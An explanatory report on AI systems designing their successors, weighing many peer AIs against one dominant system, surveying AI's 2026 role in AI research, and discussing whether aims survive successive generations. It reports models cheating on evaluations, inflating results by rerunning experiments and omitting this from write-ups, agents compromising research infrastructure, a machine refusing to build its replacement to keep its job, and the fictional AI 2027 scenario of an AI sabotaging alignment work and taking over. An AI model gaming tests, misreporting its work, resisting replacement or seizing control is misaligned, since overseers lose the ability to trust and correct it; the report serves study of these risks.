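# AI systems that design their successors: many peers or one dominant system?

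## What is the scenario, and what would it mean for one system to dominate?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Writers have discussed it since the late 1950s, mostly as a story about one machine that far surpasses everyone else. In another version, several developers each run capable AIs that do much of the work of designing their successors, and every new system enters a world that already contains others nearly as able. Many AIs might continue to coexist, or one might end up in charge. People who expect many to remain often hope, in part, that the AIs themselves might inspect new systems and stop the dangerous ones.

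### A run of generations

Suppose four developers each have one leading AI, and the four AIs score 100, 97, 94 and 90 on a common scale of research ability. Each developer uses its AI to develop a *successor*, an AI system that earlier AI systems largely designed or trained. The AI writes the training code, runs experiments, invents practice problems and grades the results, while people set the budget and decide when to release the successor. Six months later the successors score 108, 109, 103 and 99. The second developer has overtaken the first. The older systems keep running because customers still use them, and the successors, which are slightly better researchers, start work on the next round.

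Each round is a small improvement, but twenty-five rounds of 10% multiply the starting score almost elevenfold. If 100 was the level of a good human researcher, the last systems are far outside the human range. This takes twelve and a half years at one round every six months, or about two years if better AI researchers cut the round to a month. The numbers are invented, and real ability does not sit on one scale, but they illustrate how small steps can add up to fast change.

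A new system that joins the others is an *entrant*. Its *lead* is how far it is ahead of the runner-up, measured either in time (the months the runner-up needs to reach the same score) or as a ratio (here 109 to 108). While leads stay small, the systems form a *peer population* of many AIs with comparable power, none able to overrule the rest. They might also act together as a *policing collective*, which inspects entrants and restrains or removes dangerous ones. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro sketched this idea in a 2007 talk at Stanford. A commenter transcribed it under KatjaGrace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Omohundro imagined a large ecology of AIs and humans under a common constitution. Humans would probably think too slowly to watch the machines, but "AIs could monitor AIs", and each would have an interest in stopping lawbreakers.

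### Good's machine

The older picture goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

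In Good's argument, once ultraintelligent machines exist, they design all the later ones. Later writers often retell this as a program that rewrites itself, but Good mentions self-modification only as a fallback. He recalls a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and replies that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), similarly says that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, so people could let it grow larger instead.

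Good's picture differs from that of the four developers in the size of the jump and the number of machines. Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. That leaves little room for a long series of machines of nearly equal ability. The cost estimate deserves little weight, though, because Good also guessed in 1962 that all this would happen by 1978. Good mentions no rival to the first machine in the 1965 argument, but wrote briefly in the 1962 essay that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would probably meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one. Good gave no reason why they would agree to this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the phrase "intelligence recursion" for the version in which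 a whole population of AIs designs the next generation.

### Three claims that can come apart

The scenario combines three claims: capability rises in small steps, many systems remain similarly capable as it rises, and existing systems can restrain new ones. Each can be true without the others, though it is easy to accept or reject all three together.

Researchers call the rise from human-level AI to something far beyond it "takeoff", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out two ways to measure it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses clock time, with a slow takeoff lasting decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Neither measure depends on how many systems take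 part. One developer can pull ahead even if every improvement is small. If two developers start level, and one completes two rounds of 10% improvement a year while the other completes one, the faster developer is ahead by a factor of 2.6 after ten years.

Parity can also continue after a large step if everyone takes it together. The blogger Hoffman describes two ways this might happen in *Paths to singleton*. A developer with a breakthrough may earn the most by selling the algorithm or renting out the AI. Or it may fail to hide how its system works, and rivals can then copy what already works faster than the leader can develop something new.

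Still, abruptness and domination seem to go together. In the comments under KatjaGrace's post, Christiano argued that a sudden change in the value of different resources is the most realistic route to one actor's dominance. If AI research capacity went overnight from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Christiano thought the same change would matter little if it happened slowly. Small steps are therefore evidence for parity, but only weak evidence, because the argument holds only if rivals notice the change and can act on it.

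Restraint can fail even among perfect equals if attacking takes few resources or if nobody can tell a dangerous newcomer from a safe one. An AI far more capable than all the others could probably police newcomers better than any group of peers, so evidence that AIs can police newcomers would not show that they will remain peers.

### What counts as domination

Several terms describe the end state, and their meanings differ. The broadest is "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, but a world government on Earth would not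 if there were independent space colonies within reach.

A singleton can contain a lot of disagreement. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, whose citizens pursue their own goals, and adds that a superintelligent machine in this role might enforce a few background rules and otherwise stay almost invisible. A singleton could also form without any agent overpowering another. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour others who follow it. If enough agents adopt the code and can monitor compliance, the rest gain by adopting it too. Once the code is universal and detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. A policing collective that worked really well could therefore turn a population of peers into a singleton.

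Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nations and international bodies. That trend is some evidence for a singleton in the wide sense, but hardly any evidence that a single AI will rule.

That narrower outcome involves a *dominant system*, meaning one AI, or copies of it with the same aims, that no coalition of the others could stop. An AI might become dominant by gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. The holder need not be an AI; *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the US government as its example. A holder could also have this advantage and prefer not to take over.

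Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have secured world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. An AI could do enormous damage and still have no prospect of ruling afterwards.

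It can also be hard to tell whether anyone has such an advantage. One commenter under the 2014 post suggested the American atomic monopoly of 1945 as an example, because it might have allowed the United States to bomb Soviet cities and go on to dominate the world. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. The leader in an AI race could similarly overestimate or underestimate its advantage.

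### One agent or many?

AI systems become harder to count when they cooperate. Good wrote in 1962 that once the links between machines are close enough, counting them as one or as many becomes "a matter of definition". Kaj Sotala, blogging as xuenay (2016), also suspects that the difference is one of degree, and suggests that the distinction is most meaningful when each AI has developed its own concepts and cannot simply absorb what another has learned. Hoffman assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to count as one. When the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how to classify a world of "cooperative singletons", whose members began with different goals and now act as a unit, Hoffman conceded that the line was blurry.

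To judge whether one system dominates, we need to know whether a group of AIs counts as one agent or many. In most cases, this depends on whether its members share aims and whether any of them can refuse a joint plan in a way the others cannot simply override. Ten thousand copies of one model working on one task share aims, and if no copy would ever refuse the plan, they count as one agent, however many computers they run on. Rival AIs that trade with each other have different aims and can walk away, so they count as many agents.

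Mixed cases are harder. Suppose AIs with different aims sign a power-sharing deal and build an overseer that can take over any of them at will but only enforces the deal. Hoffman describes an arrangement like this. The members still want different things, but none can refuse any longer, so the overseer is a dominant system even if its task is modest. Now suppose AIs from different developers come to share the same values while each keeps the power to block the rest. Bostrom's wide definition would count them as a singleton, but they are still many by the test. The distinction matters in practice because a member that spots a mistake can stop it.

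"Sharing aims" is also ambiguous, because two copies can have identically worded goals and still conflict. If each copy's goal is to keep its own computer running, the two may compete for electricity.

### Takahashi's four futures

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a 2018 paper by Koichi Takahashi of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, gives the most complete account of where this could lead. It also adopts a stricter definition of a decisive strategic advantage, under which the holder has effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. The paper distinguishes four scenarios according to whether anything stops an AI from gaining that advantage.

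| Scenario | What happens | What keeps one agent from dominating |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One agent improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage | Nothing |
| Multipolar | Agents stall short of that point, for instance because of treaties | Politics and mutual restraint, which can break down |
| Ecosystem | Agents reach a limit on their performance and come to depend on one another | The limit itself |
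| Upper bound | Machines stay below human level and need human instructions | Lack of ability |

Six constraints separate these futures. Two concern the AI's design: whether it can act on its own in unfamiliar situations, and whether it can improve on its own design without extra computing power. If neither is possible, the upper bound holds. That case falls outside this report's question, which starts from AI at human level.

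Two more limits come from hardware. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a switch in a modern computer uses a few thousand times that. Takahashi concludes that physics allows cheap machines with the computing power of a brain, but that going far beyond it on conventional computers will take a lot of energy. New kinds of hardware would help, but an AI has to test them in physical experiments, which take time however intelligent the AI is.

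The last two constraints apply between agents and bear most directly on domination. To beat its rivals, an agent has to predict what they will do. For many problems, the work grows steeply with the size of the problem, so extra computing power adds little foresight. If each further move ahead doubled the work, an agent with ten times the computing power could look only about three moves further. Takahashi infers that a slight edge is not enough to win and that safe dominance needs a lead of several orders of magnitude. Signals also cannot travel faster than light, so scattered copies of an AI must either wait to agree or act on different information. This limits how far even one AI can behave as one agent.

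These arguments favour a lasting population, but some of Takahashi's premises already favour that outcome. They include the assumptions that new technology spreads at a constant rate and that temporary imbalances of power even out. Takahashi also notes, as an exception, that an agent that gains a large lead by luck might make it permanent before the others catch up.

A population of peer AI systems could be either the multipolar or the ecosystem scenario, and the two might look alike from inside for years. A takeover remains possible in the multipolar scenario, so peace depends on someone continuing to prevent one. In the ecosystem scenario, physical and technical limits rule out a takeover, and policing only has to prevent lesser disasters.

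Which of these futures is likely depends on matters that the definitions cannot settle:

- How much of the work of building successors do AI systems really do, and how fast is that share growing?
- Does an AI pass its aims on to the successor it helps to build, or do they drift?
- Does a small lead tend to grow, or do rivals catch up?
- Is attack cheaper than defence, so that a leader could disable its rivals before they respond?
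- Would peers stay separate, or would they have reason to merge?
- Can AIs recognise a dangerous entrant that is more capable than they are, and would they act against it?
- If AIs can cooperate well enough to police each other, what keeps them from cooperating against people?

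## How much of the work of building their successors do AI systems do today?

By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at top AI developers and running many of the experiments. People still chose the research goals, judged the results and decided what to release. Anthropic said in September that its Claude models were leading 26% of the company's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

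Experts disagree about how significant AI's current role in AI research is. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, says that some observers expect fully automated AI research to follow, while others see only a better set of software tools. Both groups have evidence, because AI does some steps of the work almost alone and plays little part in others.

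### The steps

A developer trains a model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. The model first learns to predict text and other data, which is called pre-training, and then practises tasks and learns how to behave, which is called post-training. Researchers test possible improvements on a small scale before using them in the main training run.

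| Step | What it involves | Who did it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Choosing problems and proposing new methods | Mostly people, though AI suggests next steps within a project |
| Code | Writing the programs for training and testing | Mostly AI, with people directing and reviewing |
| Experiments | Trying out a change and measuring its effect | AI runs many of them, and people decide which are worth running |
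| Data | Collecting, writing and filtering training material | Shared, in unclear proportions |
| Training run | The large computation that produces the model | AI monitors and debugs, and people decide how far to scale up |
| Evaluation | Testing what the model can do and how it behaves | AI does some of the grading, and people interpret the results |
| Release | Deciding whether customers get the model | People |

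Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has published a finer breakdown that splits the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. OpenAI used the six categories to sort the text produced by its coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, such as editing files and running programs. It published the results in September. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agent use grew in every category between January and August. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

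### Code and experiments

The change has been largest in coding. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that the AI-written share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%.

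These shares do not measure how much faster the work goes. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output compared with having no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

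AI does best on experiments with a fixed target. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

People working with AI gain less than this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants had eight hours to speed up a training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had an AI, the study measured only the gain from the older model to the newer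 one. The gain over working without AI could be much larger.

Ordinary research tasks still need a lot of human attention. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But in the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, the company reported that agents finish 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

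### Data, training runs and evaluation

Public evidence is thinner for the steps between a finished experiment and a finished model. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's systems help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models, but does not give the share of the work they do at each step.

In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, does not mention this. The example is close to one AI building another, but Luna was smaller than Sol, so it was not Sol's successor.

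AI also helps keep training runs going. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system with little explanation. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days a person would normally need.

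AI systems increasingly evaluate other AI systems. A Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier for the same purpose. Another Claude model reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site.

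Outside testers also have trouble measuring what models can do. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured ability therefore depended heavily on how METR treated its attempts to cheat. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, by November, the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. Automating the rest of the work makes this problem worse, because more models then need testing and each is harder to test.

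### Can AI carry out a whole research project?

Designing a new model requires finding a method worth using. Two studies in 2026 tested whether AI can find one without help.

In October Epoch AI published a test of whether an AI can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The human method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), makes a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and improve on a strong existing method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

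On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), while Sol's write-up did not mention them. People therefore had to check everything the models reported, which reduces the benefit of automating the work.

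GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, released during the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but that was not enough to solve the problem. Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

This is one problem, and the standard is high because Epoch AI chose a method that had already worked, while many ideas that human researchers try fail. A good researcher with the same budget might have failed too.

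Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

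The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled those of the human authors. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked other AI systems for dozens of reviews, none of which recommended acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats to the existing findings.

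The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. However, repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably does not explain them.

Anthropic reports a much better result from April 2026. Agents running on Claude worked on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

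The difference is probably that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could always tell whether they were improving, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS projects had to decide what would count as an answer. A score does not guarantee success, since Epoch AI's test also had one. The agents' result on the small problem also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so a good score there was not quite what Anthropic needed.

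Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these tests. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the leading models of November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Has AI research sped up?

Google DeepMind has set two thresholds for its models, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it. According to the forecasters at FutureSearch, the company's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached. That would suggest the model has a limited effect on the pace of research.

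Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The conflict is partly about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to the next model, and others only for a process without people, as ABC News explains. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that assists scientists. AI could also contribute a lot while progress stays at the same pace, if each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The thresholds can't show whether progress has sped up, because a model could speed up research noticeably and still fall short of them. Kavukcuoglu's remark can't show this either, because it is a company's account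 of its own success.

A large gain in coding can easily disappear in the total. Suppose a fraction *p* of the time needed for a new model goes into work that AI makes *s* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before and the two cannot overlap. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If coding takes up half the time needed to build a successor and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed. If AI sped up 90% of the work eightfold, the process would become 4.7 times faster. The gains from automation therefore grow as less human work remains, and a developer could see little change for years and then rapid acceleration.

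### How long a generation takes

Anthropic's strongest models appeared about five to six months apart: Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI's interval was shorter. METR published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026, and Epoch AI had results for GPT-6 Astra by early October. A generation therefore now takes roughly three to six months, close to the six-month rounds in the four-developer example.

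Counting each release as a generation would give a much shorter time. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but Faisal describes them as variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they are better seen as one generation. The time between releases also differs from the time it takes to build a model, because work on consecutive models overlaps. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its release, so a model can start helping with its successor before customers see it.

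Writing code no longer seems to limit how fast AI development goes. Anthropic says that doing the work now takes almost no human time but still requires computing power, and it expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI also names computing power as a limit. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, so better agents may explain only part of the increase.

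Safety measures can also lengthen a generation. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, a noticeable delay when a generation takes three months.

Restricting a single model has less effect on OpenAI's research as a whole. On 7 August the company moved work on Astra into more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might be dangerous in cyberattacks. The computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the following week, but researchers moved about 85% of that computing power to other models.

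If AI took over the remaining human steps, the length of a generation would depend mainly on how long the experiments and the training run take. More computing power, or methods that need less of it, could shorten both. But if the main training run took two months, faster thinking alone would not shorten a generation to one month.

### From writing code to designing a successor

Anthropic describes its staff's work as a ladder, on which a new employee fixes a broken button, a more experienced one finds out why a network is slow, and the most senior decide what the team should build next. Claude has become good at the first two kinds of work. Designing a successor depends most on the third kind, because someone has to decide what the new model should be good at, how it should behave, which methods to use and when to drop one that is failing. People make these decisions today, so they also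 choose the aims they try to give the model.

Anthropic argues that AI's weakness at choosing research problems may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while breakthroughs are years apart. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, Anthropic says, each researcher could direct far more work than before. It is plausible that this would speed up AI research with people still in charge, but it does not show that AI could run the process alone. Owen and Bye's results also count against the idea that AI can already carry out research reliably once the problem is chosen, since models failed to reproduce a known method and hid the weakness of the method they produced themselves.

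The gap does seem to be shrinking. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Suggestions from the best model of November 2025 were preferred to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, rising to 64% for the best model of April 2026, as judged by another Claude model that could see how the session ended. Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong, so this does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but the improvement between models is still informative. The length of tasks that models can reliably complete has also been doubling about every four months, from about an hour and a half in early 2025 to twelve hours a year later.

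OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which handles well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its research thresholds by late 2027.

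## Would each generation keep the aims of the one before?

As AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, they will increasingly decide how those successors should behave, train them, and judge whether the training succeeded. Small differences between one generation and the next could then add up until the AIs pursue something nobody chose, even if they stay evenly matched for decades.

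Keeping a predecessor's aims can mean keeping the aims that people intended it to have or the aims it actually had. These are the same only if the predecessor turned out as intended.

### Armstrong's chain

Armstrong (2008), in *Chaining God*, proposed a way for people to guide an AI far more capable than themselves. The idea seems ridiculous at first, Armstrong admitted, but a series of AIs with gradually decreasing intelligence could link the top one to people. It works in four steps:

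1. People build an AI simple enough for them to understand and trust.
2. That AI helps to create a slightly more advanced one, which must stay simple enough for its creator to understand, and checks whether it is trustworthy.
3. The new AI does the same for the next, and so on up the chain.
4. The AI at the top works out where different moral systems would lead, and people decide whether they would accept the result.

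This is a *chain of trust*, in which each AI vouches for a slightly more capable one. The fourth step depends on Armstrong's view that people are often clueless about what a decision will lead to but good at judging the consequences once they see them. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong said the approach replaces the hard problem of making an AI friendly with the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

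The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *AGI Chaining* lists what should happen when trust fails. If any AI in the chain admits to being untrustworthy, or someone else accuses it, the chain gathers diagnostic information and restarts from scratch. It also restarts if an AI passes its checks but then misbehaves. If the chain keeps failing, or the checks slow it down too much, people can settle for the level they have reached or accept an AI they cannot trust. If an AI refuses to shut down and can prevent people from forcing it to, people can only negotiate. If the chain breaks without anyone noticing, "we're probably doomed".

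Armstrong expected this to slow progress, because each AI can improve only as far as its creator can follow, supervision slows every step, and each restart goes back to an AI that people can understand. The chain also draws only on present human values, so Armstrong doubted that it would produce anything near the best possible future. A developer that followed these rules would probably fall behind rivals that did not.

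The chain also needs a trustworthy first AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) calls most current large language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. If evhub is right about current models, a trustworthy first AI may be within reach. However, people trust today's models mainly because of how they behave in tests, while Armstrong wanted people to understand the first AI.

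### How small failures add up

Suppose each handover preserves the original aims with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that *n* handovers all succeed is then 0.98ⁿ, or about 0.67 for 20 handovers and 0.36 for 50. It is about 0.60 for the 25 rounds of improvement that raise ability almost elevenfold. For the aims to survive 50 handovers with probability 0.99, each handover would have to preserve them with probability of about 0.9998.

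Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describe the same problem as a half-life. If each handover fails with probability *p* and handovers happen at intervals of τ, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

τ × log(½) / log(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.02, this is about 34 handovers, which would take 17 years at one every six months but less than three years at one a month. Faster generations therefore use up the safety margin sooner unless the checks also improve.

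Repair between steps changes the result a lot. Suppose someone notices a share of the failures and corrects them before the next handover:

| Share of failures repaired | Aims survive 20 handovers | Aims survive 50 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Half | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Nine in ten | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The failures that nobody notices now set the limit, which is why an invisible break is the worst case in Armstrong's scheme.

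The number of handovers needed also depends on how far back a repair has to go. If people notice every failure but restart from scratch each time, completing a chain of 50 takes 87 handovers on average when each one succeeds 98% of the time, and about 1,930 when each succeeds 90% of the time. Repeating only the failed step would cut the second figure to about 56, but that works only if the fault arose in that step.

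Real failures would depend on one another. If the only risk were a 2% chance that the whole method of passing on aims is unsound, 50 handovers would be no riskier than one. But AIs built by the same method may also share a blind spot and all miss the same fault. The failure rate could also rise as successors become harder to understand, or fall as later AIs get better at alignment research.

Aims can also shift a little at a time. If each handover moves them by the same small amount in a random direction, the typical total shift after 50 handovers is about seven times a single shift, because many of the shifts cancel out. If something in the training pushes them the same way every time, the total is 50 times a single shift.

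Restoring an AI's original aims requires someone who still has those aims and enough power to act on them. An AI whose aims have changed has no reason of its own to change them back, but people, an older model, or AIs from other developers could do it.

They would also need a method that removes the fault rather than just hiding it. Penalising bad behaviour that a monitor flags during training can teach the model to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor caught a model cheating on a task, they confined what the model learned from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This could prevent cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the task. They tested it only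 on small models with simple monitors.

### Why an AI would care about its successor's aims

An AI with a goal has its own reason to be careful about building a successor. Suppose an AI that aims to cure diseases builds a far more capable successor that aims to maximise a company's sales. The successor may use up the laboratories, money and computing power that the first AI needed. The first AI faces the same problem with its successor that people face with AI, and it might refuse to build one until it has solved that problem. The machine in the story Good recalled refused because it feared for its job, but an AI with no interest in its own survival could still refuse to protect its goal.

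This reason does not apply to an AI that cares only about finishing its current task or getting a high score. An AI might also misjudge its own aims and so check its successor against the wrong standard. And if a rival is about to build something more capable anyway, an AI may prefer a successor that only roughly shares its aims to no successor at all.

The reason also gives people no protection once an AI's aims have gone wrong, because a careful AI would then preserve the wrong aims.

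In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a company called OpenBrain uses an AI called Agent-4 for its research, including the design of the next model, Agent-5. Agent-4 has learned aims in training that differ from the company's written specification, and plans to align Agent-5 to itself. Copies of a weaker model, Agent-3, monitor Agent-4's work and find signs that it is sabotaging alignment research. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover.

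The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes, and most of the warning signs go away. Agent-4's drives are a jumble, so instead of trying to copy them all, it builds Agent-5 around a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Later, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart arrange for a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, to replace them both. Officially, Consensus-1 enforces a peace treaty, but its real aims are a compromise between those of the two AIs it replaced, and it eventually wipes out humanity. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and goes back to older, weaker models, much as Armstrong's restart rule requires.

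The scenario shows two ways a chain of trust can fail people, though it is not evidence that any of this will happen. In the first ending, the weaker AI catches the stronger one, Agent-4, but people do not do enough about it. Agent-4 then gets a successor that serves it, so the handover succeeds from Agent-4's point of view.

### The limits of proof

An AI that wanted to be certain its successor would serve the same goal might try to prove it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explored this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their "tiling" agents approve building similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

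In the simplest version, an agent acts only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action will serve its goal. Now suppose it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It cannot check every future action in advance, particularly if the successor will have ideas that the agent would never have. It does know that the successor will act only on what it has proved. To approve the successor, the agent therefore needs to know that whatever T proves is true. It would have to prove, for every statement φ,

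□φ → φ

where □φ means "T proves φ". A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. It says that T can prove □φ → φ only if T can already prove φ. If T could prove the formula for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

The agent therefore cannot use T to prove that a reasoner with the same axioms, or with stronger ones that include them, is reliable in general. It may be able to prove this for a reasoner with weaker axioms, but if each generation approved only such successors, the axioms would keep getting weaker. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but they considered the puzzle only partly solved and left open the case of agents that reason with probabilities.

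This matters less for real AI systems than it may seem. An AI's ability is different from the strength of its axioms, so a successor could reason from weaker axioms and still be a million times faster. A chain of 50 AIs could also start with axioms strong enough to be weakened at every step. Nobody can prove much about the aims of a large language model anyway, so developers rely on evidence, which can justify 99% confidence. But with anything short of certainty, small risks of failure again add up over the generations.

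### What passes from one model to the next

Developers already use models to train other models. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a now common method in which developers train several teacher models, each specialised in one field, and then use them to train a single final model. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra were both trained this way. A model trained on a teacher's output could acquire the teacher's faults as well as its skills.

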